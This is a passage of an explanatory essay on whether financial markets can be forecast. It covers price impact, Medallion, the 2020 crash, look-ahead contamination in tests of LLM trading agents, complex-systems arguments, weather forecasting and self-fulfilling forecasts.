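*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) uses it to charge simulated traders for their effect on prices. Suppose a stock has a daily volatility of 1.5% and a daily trading volume of $400 million, and a trader has a forecast worth 0.05% on average.

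| Order | Price impact | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 0.017% | $17 |
| $200,000 | 0.034% | $33 |
| $400,000 | 0.047% | $10 |
| $1,000,000 | 0.075% | −$250 |

This forecast can earn at most about $33 a day per stock. With equally good forecasts for 1,000 such stocks, the trader could make about $8 million a year, which is a lot for a small firm but negligible for a pension fund with $100 billion. By this formula, doubling the value of the forecast allows an order four times as large and a maximum profit eight times as large.

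Renaissance appears to have run into this limit. It stopped taking new outside money for Medallion in the 1990s, later returned what outsiders had invested, and kept the fund at around $10 billion by paying out profits. The firm's funds for outsiders are larger and hold their positions for longer. In 2020 Medallion reportedly gained 76% after fees, while the firm's main fund for outsiders lost about a fifth.

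Medallion refutes the claim that nobody can forecast prices at a profit. It also contradicts a literal reading of the hypothesis's weak form, because much of its trading relied on patterns in past prices. It fits much better with Grossman and Stiglitz's view that somebody must profit from research. Zuckerman puts its total trading profits at more than $100 billion over 31 years, or a little over $3 billion a year. That is about 0.01% of the value of all US shares in 2018. Prices can contain errors this small without ordinary investors being able to profit from them.

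### Did anyone foresee the coronavirus crash?

The crash of early 2020 is a harder case because profiting from it did not depend on tiny pricing errors or fast computers. China locked down the city of Wuhan on 23 January, and the World Health Organization declared an international emergency a week later. The S&P 500 kept rising until 19 February, then lost a third of its value in 23 trading days. Some writers on LessWrong, a forum devoted to reasoning well, said they had predicted the crash, and a few reported large gains from options that paid out if share prices fell. Richard Meadows replied that spring with *The EMH Aten't Dead*, a defence of the efficient-market hypothesis.

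The best evidence for the forum writers' view is that the essential facts were public for weeks. But investors had not ignored the virus. Stefano Ramelli and Alexander Wagner found that US companies with more exposure to China were already doing worse than others in January. Investors seem to have treated the outbreak as a Chinese problem until it spread in Italy in late February.

That may have been a mistake, or a reasonable bet that went wrong. SARS in 2003, swine flu in 2009 and Ebola in 2014 also alarmed people, but none caused a comparable crash. Suppose an option costs $1 and pays $10 if an outbreak crashes the market. Someone who buys one at every alarm breaks even if a crash follows one alarm in ten. A buyer with no special insight would therefore expect a tenfold gain like the one in 2020 once in a while, and people who bought such options in 2014 had less reason to write about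 their losses.

Some professionals made very large profits. Pershing Square, Bill Ackman's investment firm, spent $27 million on contracts that insured corporate bonds against default and sold them in March for $2.6 billion. It had lost about $4 billion on the drug company Valeant a few years earlier, so its overall record is more mixed than its most famous trade suggests.

Predicting the pandemic was not enough to predict share prices. In April 2020, US unemployment reached its highest level since the 1930s, yet the S&P 500 rose by nearly 13%. By August the index had reached a new record. Anyone who predicted the disease correctly and kept betting against shares lost most or all of the profit they had made when prices fell. The episode is decent evidence that careful amateurs sometimes judge an event better than the market does. Showing that they can do so regularly would require a record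 of many forecasts, including false alarms.

### When an AI has already read the answer

Large language models can process more news and company accounts than any analyst. They are easy to test on old data, but most such tests have a serious flaw called look-ahead contamination. A model learns from huge amounts of text written up to a certain date, its training cutoff. If researchers test it on an earlier period, its training text may already include what happened to prices.

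Without providing any data, Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, how particular shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. The model named the right direction 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. The correlation between its ranking of the moves and the true ranking was 0.69. For periods after the model's training cutoff, the correlation was only 0.25, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A report such as PYMNTS's *JPMorgan AI Agents Beat Traditional Investment Portfolios in Historical Simulations* (2026) is therefore weak evidence of skill unless the simulations cover only dates the models had not read about.

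Future information can also leak in through the data. A headline published at 4:05 p.m. carries the same date as that day's closing price, although the market closed at 4:00. Wang tested a rule that bought shares after good company news and bet against them after bad news. When headlines were matched to prices by date, the rule earned 0.32% a trade in 2026. When it could use each headline only after its minute of publication and traded at the next opening price, it lost 0.067% a trade. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *A Review of Large Language Models for Stock Price Forecasting*, warn of a cruder leak, in which the text given to the model already reports the share price surge that the model then "predicts".

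Even the choice of shares can reveal information about the future. Wang used 56 companies that are large today. An equal investment in each returned 40% in 2020, compared with 17% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500, because a list of today's large companies leaves out those that have since shrunk.

Researchers can avoid contamination by collecting forecasts live, before anyone knows the outcome. Chen and Pu (2026) did this in *Autonomous Market Intelligence*, using an unnamed American model that searched the web every night and scored each company in the Russell 1000, an index of large US companies. In *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, a working paper from Spain's market regulator, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026) asked four chatbots each month to score the 35 shares in Spain's main index. Live tests are slow, though, and nobody can rerun them for the same period with a newer model.

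Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, tested ten models on past prices of the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, and replaced company names and dates with codes. When one model could see the real names, it explained its trades by calling the distiller Kweichow Moutai a "liquor leader" and recalling a chipmaker's jump on a particular day in October, although it had received only prices and figures calculated from them. With codes, it wrote only about recent returns and volatility. Zhu and colleagues also asked ten models to identify the hidden companies, and the best model's first guess was right in only 3% of cases.

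Disguising news is much harder. Dehkordi and colleagues masked company names in news about S&P 500 companies, and commercial models still identified the company in 62% to 74% of cases, against a baseline of 28%. Their own model's daily forecasts had a correlation of about 0.06 with returns in the two quarters they used to develop it. They fixed their analysis plan before looking at the final test data, which ran from January to July 2026. On that data the correlation fell to 0.02, which could easily be chance.

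### What the AI traders earned

The table gives the main results before any adjustment for risk.

| Study | Period | Models | Trading costs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Pu | April 2025 to January 2026, live | Latest version of one American model | Estimated but not subtracted | 20 top-scored shares gained about 50%; the index gained 26% |
| Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk | April 2025 to January 2026, live | ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Perplexity | None | Beat the index by 0.35% to 3.04% a month, depending on the instructions |
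| Zhu and colleagues | January 2024 to April 2026, masked | Ten, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.05% to buy, 0.15% to sell | From −24% to +85%; the index gained 37% |
| Wang | January to November 2026, masked | Six small and mid-sized models | 0.05% plus charges for price moves | From −0.6% to +8.1% on average; the S&P 500 fund gained 12.1% |

Chen and Pu's result is the most impressive. Their strategy bought the 20 highest-scored shares at each day's opening price and replaced about 57% of them the next day. The gap between buying and selling prices was only about 0.02%, so ordinary trading costs would have taken a small part of the profit. The paper's text gives the excess return as 0.18% a day, but its tables give 0.33%, with t-statistics of 2.5 and 3.0. Both are large, though the record covers only 158 trading days in a strongly rising market. The model's scores did not help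 to find bad shares, and across all the companies they had no correlation with the next day's return. Chen and Pu suggest that this is because good news is clear while companies obscure bad news, but luck in 20 shares could produce much the same pattern.

Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk bought the five shares that chatbots scored highest each month and bet against the five scored lowest. When the chatbots were asked simple questions, like those a casual investor might ask, the strategy beat the index by 0.35% a month, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Detailed instructions about which figures to use raised this to 2.24%. It reached 3.04% when people also corrected the chatbots' mistakes, such as using the accounts of Amadeus Fire, a German company, instead of those of the Spanish travel firm Amadeus.

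They conclude that chatbots can outperform the market if people supervise them, but the human corrections weaken the test because they could continue after the first trading day of the month, when the person making them could have seen how prices were moving. The share of correct predictions was 57.9% before the corrections and 57.1% after, so the extra profit came from the few stocks at the top and bottom of the list. Ten monthly results are too few to establish much.

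Five of Zhu and colleagues' ten language models beat the Chinese index. The researchers split each model's gain into the part due to the market, the part due to broad styles such as holding volatile or recently rising shares, and the remainder, which they treated as skill in picking shares. The remainder was negative for nine models and 0.2% over more than two years for the tenth, Claude Opus 4.7. An older kind of machine-learning model, trained on prices up to 2022, gained 87%, slightly more than the best language model, and its worst fall was 7%, compared with 24% for that language model.

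Moving into a style before it does well would also be skill, but the split counts it as style, which makes it somewhat unfair as a measure of the models. *AI cannot pick stocks* (Klement, 2026) draws a broader conclusion than the test supports. The models were given no news or company accounts, so they could not use their main advantage, which is reading.

Wang let the agents read the news, but their returns did not change significantly when Wang removed the headlines or, in separate tests, gave them headlines about the wrong companies. Across 91 runs in 2020, 2022 and 2026, no agent earned a statistically significant excess return, and the average was −2.3% a year. In the coronavirus crash, the agents held 69% of their money in shares at the peak and 14% at the bottom, then bought back too late. A simple rule that followed price trends made more than any agent in both 2020 and 2026, though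 it also lost money in 2022.

Two runs of the same model that differed only in a random starting number ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The gap between the best and worst models in 2026 was 8.7 points, so a contest in which each model runs only once is weak evidence of which is best. Nof1, an American AI lab, held such a contest with real money in late 2025. Six models each received $10,000 to trade cryptocurrency contracts for just over two weeks. Two made money, and the others lost between 31% and 63%. A Chinese share index whose members a language model selects returned 23.2% in its first year, while two comparable indexes returned 11.6% and 14.7%, according to Caixin's *AI-Powered Stock Index Bests Benchmarks in Debut Year* (2025). Luck could easily explain a single year of such results.

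Zhang and Zhang, who write from a hedge fund's point of view, recommend testing a strategy through at least one rising and one falling market. Most published tests are much shorter. Zhang and Zhang also show how quickly trading costs add up. A strategy that gains 0.30% a day returns 113% in a year, but a trading cost of 0.10% a day reduces this to 65%. Language models stronger than those in these studies now exist and may get better results. Clean evidence about them will take time, because only market data from after a model's training cutoff can provide a clean test, and little of it exists when the model is released.

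### From $35 to $2 million

In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026), Scott Alexander described a conference of forecasting companies. One founder said that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. Another company, FutureSearch, said that it was beating the stock market by 25% with bets for and against shares that balanced out, so that moves in the overall market did not matter. Alexander believed both claims but allowed that the second might be luck. If FutureSearch's portfolio had a volatility of 15% a year, a 25% gain in one year would have a t-statistic of about 1.7, which is below the usual threshold for statistical significance.

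Luck is a less likely explanation for the Kalshi profit. In a fair game, a player who starts with $35 ends with $35 on average, so the chance of reaching $2 million is at most 35 in 2 million, or about 1 in 57,000. If a million people tried, up to about 17 might succeed by luck, and those winners are the people one would expect to meet at a conference. But the same founder's AI also placed third in a forecasting tournament against people, which suggests some skill.

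Alexander asked whether the AI could grow its money by the same factor over the next seven months, to more than $100 billion. The founder said no, because the AI had already taken most of the easy profits on Kalshi. According to Alexander, a skilled human may need hours to find a wrong price and can then bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. The AI can do this in hundreds of markets a week, but the amount it can bet in each is still limited.

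Suppose the AI finds 200 wrong prices a week, can bet $5,000 on each, and gains 5% on average. It then earns $50,000 a week, or $1.5 million in seven months. Until it has the $1 million needed to place every available bet, it can increase its income by reinvesting its winnings. After that, its income stays at $50,000 a week even if it has more money. The founder added that other people with similar AIs were starting to compete for the same bets, which would reduce that income.

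## Complicated and complex systems, and which kind a market is

Skilled traders earn money from small pricing errors, but nobody has a formula for next year's prices. A common explanation is that a market is a complex system, while a jet engine is only complicated. A complicated system has many parts, but one can work out its behaviour from the parts and the fixed relations between them. In a complex system, the parts respond to one another and to the whole, so the system's behaviour and even its rules can change. Writers distinguish the two kinds differently, which affects what they conclude about prediction.

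### Billiard balls and ball games

The American mathematician Warren Weaver drew an early version of the distinction in *Science and Complexity* (1948), using the example of a billiard table. Nineteenth-century physicists could predict the path of one ball and, with much more effort, of two or three. Ten or fifteen balls take too much calculation. With millions of balls the problem becomes easier again, as long as they move in a disorderly way. Nobody can trace a particular ball, but one can calculate how many hit a stretch of rail each second and how far a ball travels on average between collisions. Weaver called this disorganised complexity. Life insurers depend on it, since they cannot predict when a given customer will die but know roughly how many will die this year.

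Averages stop working when the parts are connected in particular ways. If someone lined up the balls and sent them off along parallel paths, they would never collide, and the formulas would give wrong answers. Weaver called problems with many connected parts organised complexity. His examples include ageing, the behaviour of a labour union and the price of wheat, whose weekly changes Kendall soon afterwards found almost impossible to forecast. Weaver hoped science would learn to handle such problems within fifty years, with the help of electronic computers and teams from many fields.

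The economist Friedrich Hayek adopted Weaver's terms but was much less hopeful. In *The Pretence of Knowledge*, his lecture on receiving the economics prize, Hayek (1974) argued that prices depend on what each of a great many people knows, and that no observer can collect all of it. Economists could calculate every price from their equations if they could fill in all the numbers. Hayek cited sixteenth-century Spanish scholars who held that only God could know the "mathematical price" of a thing.

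Hayek compared the economist to a spectator at a ball game between players of about equal skill. Someone who knew the state of each player's attention, heart, lungs and muscles at every moment could probably predict the result. The spectator can't, but can soon tell which game it is and what kinds of moves to expect. Hayek called such forecasts pattern predictions, because they cover the general features of what will happen but not the particular events. They can still turn out false. His 1964 essay *The Theory of Complex Phenomena* gives the example of the theory of evolution, which can't predict which species will appear next but would be in doubt if horses began to have foals with wings.

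Many forecasts that work in markets are pattern predictions. One can expect fat tails, a turbulent week after a turbulent day, and a crash after roughly half of all industry booms in which prices double, without knowing when any crash will come.

Hayek thought the obstacle was missing facts, because computers could easily do the calculations once someone had the data. *Lesser Degrees of Explanation* identifies a second problem implied in Hayek's method, which is that a theory may be too loosely specified to give a full explanation even with all the data. The two problems have different remedies. Heart monitors on the players would supply some of the missing facts, but they would not help someone who does not know how a tired player decides where to pass.

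### Rockets, children and rainforests

The contrast between "complicated" and "complex" became popular through writing on management and public policy. In *Complicated and Complex Systems*, a paper for a commission on Canadian health care, Glouberman and Zimmerman (2002) compared sending a rocket to the moon with raising a child. Sending a rocket requires formulas and experts in many fields, and each success makes the next more likely because rockets are alike in the ways that matter. Raising one child gives parents experience but doesn't ensure success with the next, and expertise helps but is neither necessary nor sufficient.

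*A Leader's Framework for Decision Making* (Snowden and Boone, 2007) presents the Cynefin framework, which sorts the situations managers face into five kinds. In a complicated situation, cause and effect are clearly related, although it may take an expert to see how. In a complex one, nobody can work out the right answer in advance. Snowden and Boone's example of a complicated system is a Ferrari, which a mechanic can take apart and put back together unchanged, and their example of a complex one is the Brazilian rainforest, where species die out and a farming project can reroute the water.

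These definitions put a jet engine in different classes. Weaver would place it in organised complexity, along with the price of wheat, because it has thousands of interrelated variables. Glouberman and Zimmerman would call it complicated, like the rocket. Snowden and Boone would too, but they classify situations rather than objects, so the same share purchase may be complicated for the clerk who processes it and complex for the manager who chose the share. Hayek's criterion is whether anyone can gather the facts, and the engine's maker can gather them.

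### Five tests

The definitions are more useful if we ask how each property helps a forecaster. If the rules are fixed, relationships that held last year will hold next year. If the parts are separable, the forecaster can study each one alone and add up the results. Stable boundaries limit what might matter, and repeatable experiments let the forecaster change one thing and see what happens. A system whose parts learn can lose all of these advantages.

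| | Jet engine | Roulette wheel | Weather | Exchange's matching software | Market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, until the exchange changes them | No |
| Separable parts | Mostly | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Stable boundaries | Mostly | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Repeatable experiments | Yes | Roughly | Only in simulation | Exactly | No |
| Parts that learn | No | No | No | No | Yes |

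Engineers can run a jet engine's compressor on its own and test the whole engine on a stand as often as they like. The air inside is turbulent, and nobody can calculate its motion in full detail, but engineers can still predict the thrust closely because they need only the air's combined effect and can check it by experiment.

The roulette wheel does as well as the engine on these tests, yet most players can't predict it because the result depends on the speeds of the ball and wheel, which they rarely measure. According to a column in Jewish World Review, building a wearable computer to predict roulette was a rite of passage for mathematically minded investors by the 1970s. Michael Small and Chi Kong Tse reported in 2012 that timing the ball and the wheel could turn the usual average loss of 2.7% per bet into a gain of at least 18%. Unpredictability therefore doesn't prove that a system is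 complex, since even a simple machine can be unpredictable to someone who lacks the right measurements.

The weather falls between the engine and the market. Its physical laws don't change and its parts don't learn. But forecasters can't study the air over France separately from the air over the Atlantic, and they can rerun last Tuesday with a warmer sea only in a computer simulation.

### The exchange and the market that runs on it

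A stock exchange's matching software pairs orders to buy with orders to sell. Under the most common rule, the best price trades first, and if several offers have the same price, the earliest trades first. Suppose Ann offers 100 shares at $10.02, then Bob offers 200 at $10.02 and Carla 300 at $10.03. A buyer asks for 250 shares at no more than $10.02. The software takes 100 from Ann and 150 from Bob, and leaves Bob's other 50 on offer. Anyone with the rule book and the list of orders can work this out by hand, and running yesterday's orders through the software again will reproduce yesterday's trades.

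We can rerun the day with one extra order, from a fund that asks for 400 shares at up to $10.03 just before the buyer arrives. The software gives the fund all of Ann's and Bob's shares and 100 of Carla's, so the buyer gets nothing. The rerun shows exactly what the software does with a list of orders, but the different trade would also have changed the orders people sent. We can't tell from the rerun whether the buyer would have offered more or given up, or whether Carla would have withdrawn her other 200 shares after seeing the price rise.

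A human-built market has a complicated part that people designed, including the software and the rule book, and a complex part that nobody designed, the behaviour of the people and programs that use it. Facebook's stock market listing in May 2012 shows how differently the two can go wrong. On the first day of trading, Nasdaq's software calculated an opening price, then checked whether any orders had changed in the meantime. Orders kept changing, so it kept recalculating, and trading opened about half an hour late. Engineers found the fault and worked around it that morning. By September the share price had fallen from $38 to less than $18. Commentators blamed doubts about advertising on mobile phones and the prospect of early shareholders selling, but nobody can rerun that summer without one of these factors to measure its effect.

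Traders' behaviour also changes more than any exchange's rules do. McLean and Pontiff found that published patterns lose more than half their returns as people read the research and trade on it. Outsiders can enter at any time with new methods, and an outbreak in Wuhan can become the main influence on American share prices within weeks.

### From "no exact model" to "no useful prediction"

Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith have drawn the strongest conclusion from this class of systems. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that nobody can model a complex system well enough to emulate it, that is, to reproduce its behaviour on a computer. Their argument has four premises:

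1. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms carry out mathematical models.
2. A computer can therefore reproduce a system's behaviour only if someone has an adequate model of that system.
3. Mathematics can model complex systems "only partially, approximately, and for limited purposes".
4. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, the human body in its natural and social surroundings.

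They conclude that artificial general intelligence is impossible. The same reasoning would rule out a complete emulation of a stock market, since its traders are human.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. In a review of their 2022 book on Philosophie.ch, the philosopher Jonathan Simon lists the seven features they use to identify complex systems. For example, the parts and boundaries change over time, a steady supply of energy keeps the system from settling down, and small differences at the start can lead to large ones later. *Non-linear dependences in finance* (2013) gives a similar list for economies, including varied participants, networks of banks and companies, and trajectories that depend on their past.

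Landgrebe and Smith put most emphasis on non-ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one long history equals the average over all the histories that might have happened. Their example, from the physicist Ole Peters, is a gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average multiplier is 1.05, so the average across many players grows by 5% a round. But a win and a loss together multiply the money by 0.9, so a single player who keeps going loses about 5% a round. After 20 rounds, players who started with $100 have $265 on average, while the typical player has $35.

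Landgrebe and Smith then apply the idea to machine learning. A model's error on past data is a fair estimate of its future error only if past and future cases come from the same distribution. They argue that this is never true of complex systems, so good results on old data don't guarantee good results later. *Confronting Machine Learning With Financial Research* (2021) makes a similar point about markets, where the distribution of the data changes over time.

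The premises support the claim that nobody will have a complete model of a market, but not the claim that nobody can usefully predict one. Peters's gamble is non-ergodic, yet its odds are known, and one can calculate that about a quarter of players will be ahead after 20 rounds. Landgrebe and Smith's warning that this simple example does not generalise to real complex systems is fair, but the example shows that non-ergodicity alone does not prevent forecasting.

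A forecast can still succeed without a guarantee. *Theory of Financial Risk* accepts that markets no longer behave as they did thirty years earlier, but assumes that they change slowly enough, over several years, for the recent past to remain a useful guide. How useful it is depends on what is being forecast. A volatility formula that Engle and Bollerslev developed in the 1980s still works, while many patterns in returns faded soon after they were published.

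A model also needs to be only as good as its purpose requires. Campbell and Thompson's monthly forecast was nearly useless as a model of the market, but an investor could still have gained from it. Simon makes a related point about space flight. Nobody can solve the equations exactly for even three bodies moving under gravity, but NASA still steered its DART spacecraft into an asteroid.

Landgrebe and Smith concede much of this. They accept that computers can run partial models of complex systems, and their *Why machines do not understand* (2023) called a weather forecast "a partial emulation of the actual weather". They also say that a complex system's behaviour would be computable if someone had the right equations and starting conditions, and that the trouble is obtaining them. This is close to Hayek's view about missing facts, and he concluded that pattern predictions remain possible.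 Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) called Landgrebe and Smith's premises "strong but leaky", and noted that nobody knows whether some future mathematics could fully model complex systems.

### Hurricanes

The weather has most of the features on Landgrebe and Smith's list, and forecasters keep getting better at predicting it. Peter Bauer, Alan Thorpe and Gilbert Brunet reported in 2015 that forecasts for three to ten days ahead had been improving by about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast was as accurate as a five-day forecast had been ten years earlier.

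Machine learning has since sped this up. Google DeepMind's hurricane model, published in August 2026, makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones (AFP, *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, November 2026). Michael Lowry, in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026), compared it with the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts for the season up to 6 September. The model predicted storms' paths better, by up to 30% at five days, and their strength about as well. It learned from past weather, a method that Landgrebe and Smith say carries no guarantee.

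Forecasters still face a limit, because errors in measuring today's weather grow until, after about two weeks, a detailed forecast is little better than the seasonal average. Simon distinguishes modelling a particular hurricane from modelling hurricanes in general, just as Hayek distinguishes events from patterns. Nobody can predict the day a hurricane will hit Florida next year, but insurers can estimate how many storms to expect.

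Weather forecasters have advantages that share forecasters lack. Forty years of records contain nearly 15,000 days of global weather, all governed by the same physics, and forecasters find out within days whether they were right. The whole US share market has produced only about 1,200 monthly returns since 1926, under changing laws, companies and investors. Investors who act on a forecast can also move share prices, a problem weather forecasters don't face.

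Contracts that depend on the weather separate the effect of complexity from that of competition. The price of the orange juice futures that Roll studied depends partly on whether Florida will freeze. Meteorologists can often see a freeze coming several days ahead, but traders read the same forecasts, so the price has usually risen before the cold arrives. Roll even found that changes in the futures price helped to predict errors in the official temperature forecasts. Competition among traders left price changes unpredictable even though the temperature itself was fairly predictable.

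### Can machine learning forecast markets?

In *Why AI will never predict financial markets*, the academic Daniel Bloch makes a claim similar to Landgrebe and Smith's, but only about markets. He argues that machine learning cannot capture the laws behind price swings statistically, however much data it analyses.

The mathematics of forecast errors gives some support for this. Suppose daily returns average zero and have a volatility of 1%. Always forecasting zero gives an average squared error of 1, in squared percentage points. A flexible model that mistakes noise for a pattern and forecasts a rise or fall of 0.3% each day has an average squared error of 1 + 0.3², or 1.09. Andreoletti (2026), in *Forecast collapse of transformer-based models under squared loss in financial time series*, studied this problem for transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. Where the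 past contains almost no information about future returns, the best forecast is a return of zero, and a more flexible model only adds false patterns. But this result assumes returns are nearly unforecastable, so it can't show that all returns are.

Other evidence points the opposite way. Arpitrage, in *6. Signal and Noise*, reports research by Timmerman and Vulicev in which forecasts of excess returns improved steadily as the models were trained with more computing power. Over the past thirty years, 25% more computing would have raised an investor's Sharpe ratio by roughly 10%. If the same relation held for larger increases, doubling the computing would raise the ratio by about a third. These figures apply to one investor with more computing than the rest of the market, though, and the gain would shrink if rivals added computing too.

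Taken literally, Bloch's "never" is wrong. Gu, Kelly and Xiu's neural network forecast individual share returns slightly better than chance, and Medallion made billions from statistical patterns in prices. The weaker claim that machine learning will not discover a lasting formula for prices holds up. Vasant Dhar, who ran machine-learning investment programs for two decades, takes this view in *Machine Learning Won't Crack the Stock Market*. He does not believe there is a code to crack, only a constant search for an edge.

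### What the word "complex" explains

Calling a market complex explains some of its behaviour if we also describe how its parts interact. In 1999 Thomas Lux and Michele Marchesi simulated traders who switched between buying shares that looked cheap and following the crowd, depending on which had been paying better and on what other traders were doing. The simulated news followed a bell curve, but the returns had fat tails and their large moves came in clusters. Interaction among traders is therefore enough to produce these patterns. Other mechanisms can produce them too, so the simulation does not prove that real markets work this way.

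Complexity also explains why a forecasting rule can stop working without any error in the original analysis, and why economists still argue about the causes of the 1987 crash while engineers can usually determine why an engine failed. It doesn't explain why price changes are so hard to forecast. A coin is about as simple as a system can be, yet the contract on the coin with an unknown bias had an expected price change of zero. The weather is complex, but its forecasts work. For a contract on either one, whether the price change can be forecast depends on whether traders have already used the available information.

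Knowing that a system is complex is even less help in judging how far ahead a forecast can reach or which features it can cover. The results of the separate tests are more useful for that. Neither the weather nor the market has separable parts, and neither can be fully rerun. The biggest difference between them is that traders learn, including from forecasts of what they will do.

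## How forecasts change the market they forecast

Publishing a forecast of a share price may change the price, because people who read the forecast can trade on it, whereas a hurricane's path does not depend on its forecast. In 1936 the British economist John Maynard Keynes compared professional investors to entrants in a newspaper competition. Entrants had to pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize went to whoever came closest to the average choice. A sensible entrant ignored their own taste and tried to guess everyone else's. Because the others were doing the same, entrants had to guess "what average opinion expects the average opinion to be".

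*How low-cost AI universal approximators reshape market efficiency* (Barucca and Morone, 2025) describes a numerical version that the *Financial Times* ran in 1997. Each entrant chose a number from 0 to 100, and the winner was the one closest to two-thirds of the average. If the others choose at random, the average is 50 and the best choice is 33. If everyone works that out and chooses 33, the best choice is 22, and repeating the reasoning leads to 15 and eventually to 0. Many entrants chose 0, but the average was 18.9 and the winning number was 13. They lost because they expected everyone else to reason as far as they had. An investor who rightly thinks a share is overpriced can lose money in the same way, by expecting other investors to see it too.

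The fund manager George Soros used the word reflexivity for feedback between investors' beliefs and the facts those beliefs are about. One of his examples is the boom in American conglomerates in the 1960s. Suppose a company earns $1 million, has a million shares and is popular enough that its shares sell for $30, or 30 times earnings. It issues 333,333 new shares to buy a dull company that also earns $1 million but costs only $10 million. Earnings per share rise from $1 to $1.50, although neither business earns any more than before. Investors who believed the company would grow can now point to that increase as evidence. If they still pay 30 times earnings, the share price rises to $45, which makes the next purchase cheaper. The process stops when the company can no longer find large enough businesses to buy, and then it can run in reverse.

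### Forecasts that defeat or fulfil themselves

A forecast is performative if publishing it or acting on it changes the outcome. Let f be the published forecast and g(f) the outcome that follows. The forecast is right only if

g(f) = f

For the weather, g(f) is the same whatever the forecast.

If traders trust a forecast that a share will jump next Friday, they buy it today and push the price up early, as in the patent example, so the jump doesn't happen on Friday. A forecast of Friday's price may still be right. Trading of this kind probably explains much of why patterns in returns shrink after researchers publish them.

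Option pricing provides an example of a self-fulfilling forecast. In 1973 Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for the price of an option. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie found that it fitted actual prices rather poorly at first. Traders then used it to find options that seemed too cheap or too expensive, and their trades moved prices towards the formula. The fit worsened after the crash of October 1987, when traders began to pay much more for protection against large falls than the formula implied.

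In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani asked whether a public forecast can be right when people react to it. They showed that it can if the forecaster knows how people will react and the reaction has no sudden jumps. Suppose farmers plant more wheat when they expect a higher price, so that

price at harvest = $9 − half the forecast price

Suppose that, once farmers respond, a forecast of $8 leads to a price of $5, and a forecast of $5 leads to $6.50. A forecast of $6 leads to $6, so it is right even though every farmer has acted on it. Such a forecast exists if prices must stay within some range and the outcome changes without jumps as the forecast changes. At the bottom of the range the outcome cannot be below the forecast, and at the top it cannot be above it, so the two must be equal somewhere in the range. Finding that forecast requires knowing how farmers will react,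 which is usually the hard part. An efficient price is similar, since it is still the best estimate of value after everyone has traded on it.

### The El Farol bar

Arthur (1994), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, described a case where no shared forecast can be right. In his example, based on the El Farol bar in Santa Fe, a hundred people decide separately each week whether to go. They enjoy the evening only if fewer than 60 come, so they go if they expect fewer than 60 and stay home if they expect more. They know only how many came in past weeks.

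If everyone forecasts attendance of 40, all 100 people go, whereas nobody goes if everyone forecasts 80. Attendance drops from 100 to 0 as the shared forecast passes 60, so Grunberg and Modigliani's condition fails and no forecast above or below 60 comes true. This holds for any forecasting rule that everyone uses.

Arthur therefore gave people different rules. Suppose the last five attendances were 76, 40, 56, 22 and 35. Someone who expects a repeat of last week forecasts 35 and goes. Someone who expects a two-week cycle forecasts 22 and also goes, while someone who expects a five-week cycle forecasts 76 and stays at home. In the computer simulation, each person had a random set of such rules and acted on whichever had been most accurate so far. Regular cycles soon disappeared, because people who expected a crowd stayed away. Average attendance settled at 60. About 40% of the rules in use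 forecast more than 60 and the rest forecast fewer, although the rules people relied on kept changing.

Attendance corrects itself because a widely shared forecast proves wrong, and people then switch to rules that forecast the opposite. If 70% of the rules in use predicted a crowd, only about 30 people would come, and rules that had predicted about 30 would gain followers. The simulation is deterministic, yet attendance looks random. Zambrano (2004) analysed the problem as a game and found that the simulated attendance resembles what would happen if people decided at random, with probabilities that no one could gain by changing alone.

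An observer can thus forecast the long-run average well, but the visitors have no reliable rule for predicting next Thursday's attendance. Arthur doubted that more sophisticated forecasters would change this. But the pattern depends on their forecasts being different. A hundred forecasters with identical methods, however skilled, would all make the same choice, leaving the bar either full or empty every week.

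### Traders who learn at different speeds

For *Asset Pricing Under Endogenous Expectations in an Artificial Stock Market* (1996), Arthur, Holland and three colleagues built a simulated stock market to find out whether economists or traders explained real markets better. Many traders believed in trends and crowd psychology, and the paper quotes Soros calling the efficient-market theory "patently false".

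The simulated market had 25 traders, who divided their money between a safe bond and a share with an uncertain dividend. Each trader had 100 forecasting rules and relied on those that had recently been most accurate. A rule might forecast a rise whenever the price was above its average over the past 100 periods. Every so often, the program replaced each trader's worst rules with new ones made by altering or combining the others.

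When the program replaced rules every 1,000 periods on average, the price settled close to the value that identical, perfectly rational traders would have set. Rules based on price trends were useless and mostly died out. When the program replaced rules every 250 periods, trend rules survived, temporary bubbles and crashes appeared, and trading volume roughly tripled. Trend rules can become accurate if enough traders use them, because those traders all buy after a rise and so cause another. When rules are replaced slowly, a trader with a trend rule is usually the only one using it, and the other traders' orders make its forecast wrong.

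The faster-learning market was hardly more volatile, with a standard deviation of returns of 2.1007 versus 2.1002 in the slower one. Its returns had slightly fatter tails than a bell curve, with a kurtosis 0.34 higher, but this excess was far smaller than in real share returns. LeBaron, Arthur and Palmer (1999), in *Time series properties of an artificial stock market*, reported that the simulated market also reproduced some of the predictability of real returns, both from fundamentals and from past prices.

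The result may partly reflect how the program worked. Norman Ehrentreich later argued that the program's method of altering rules was biased towards adding conditions about price trends, and that with an unbiased method the traders learned to ignore trends. The simulation still illustrates how trend-following can sustain itself, but it is weak evidence that faster learning causes this in real markets.

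### The minority game

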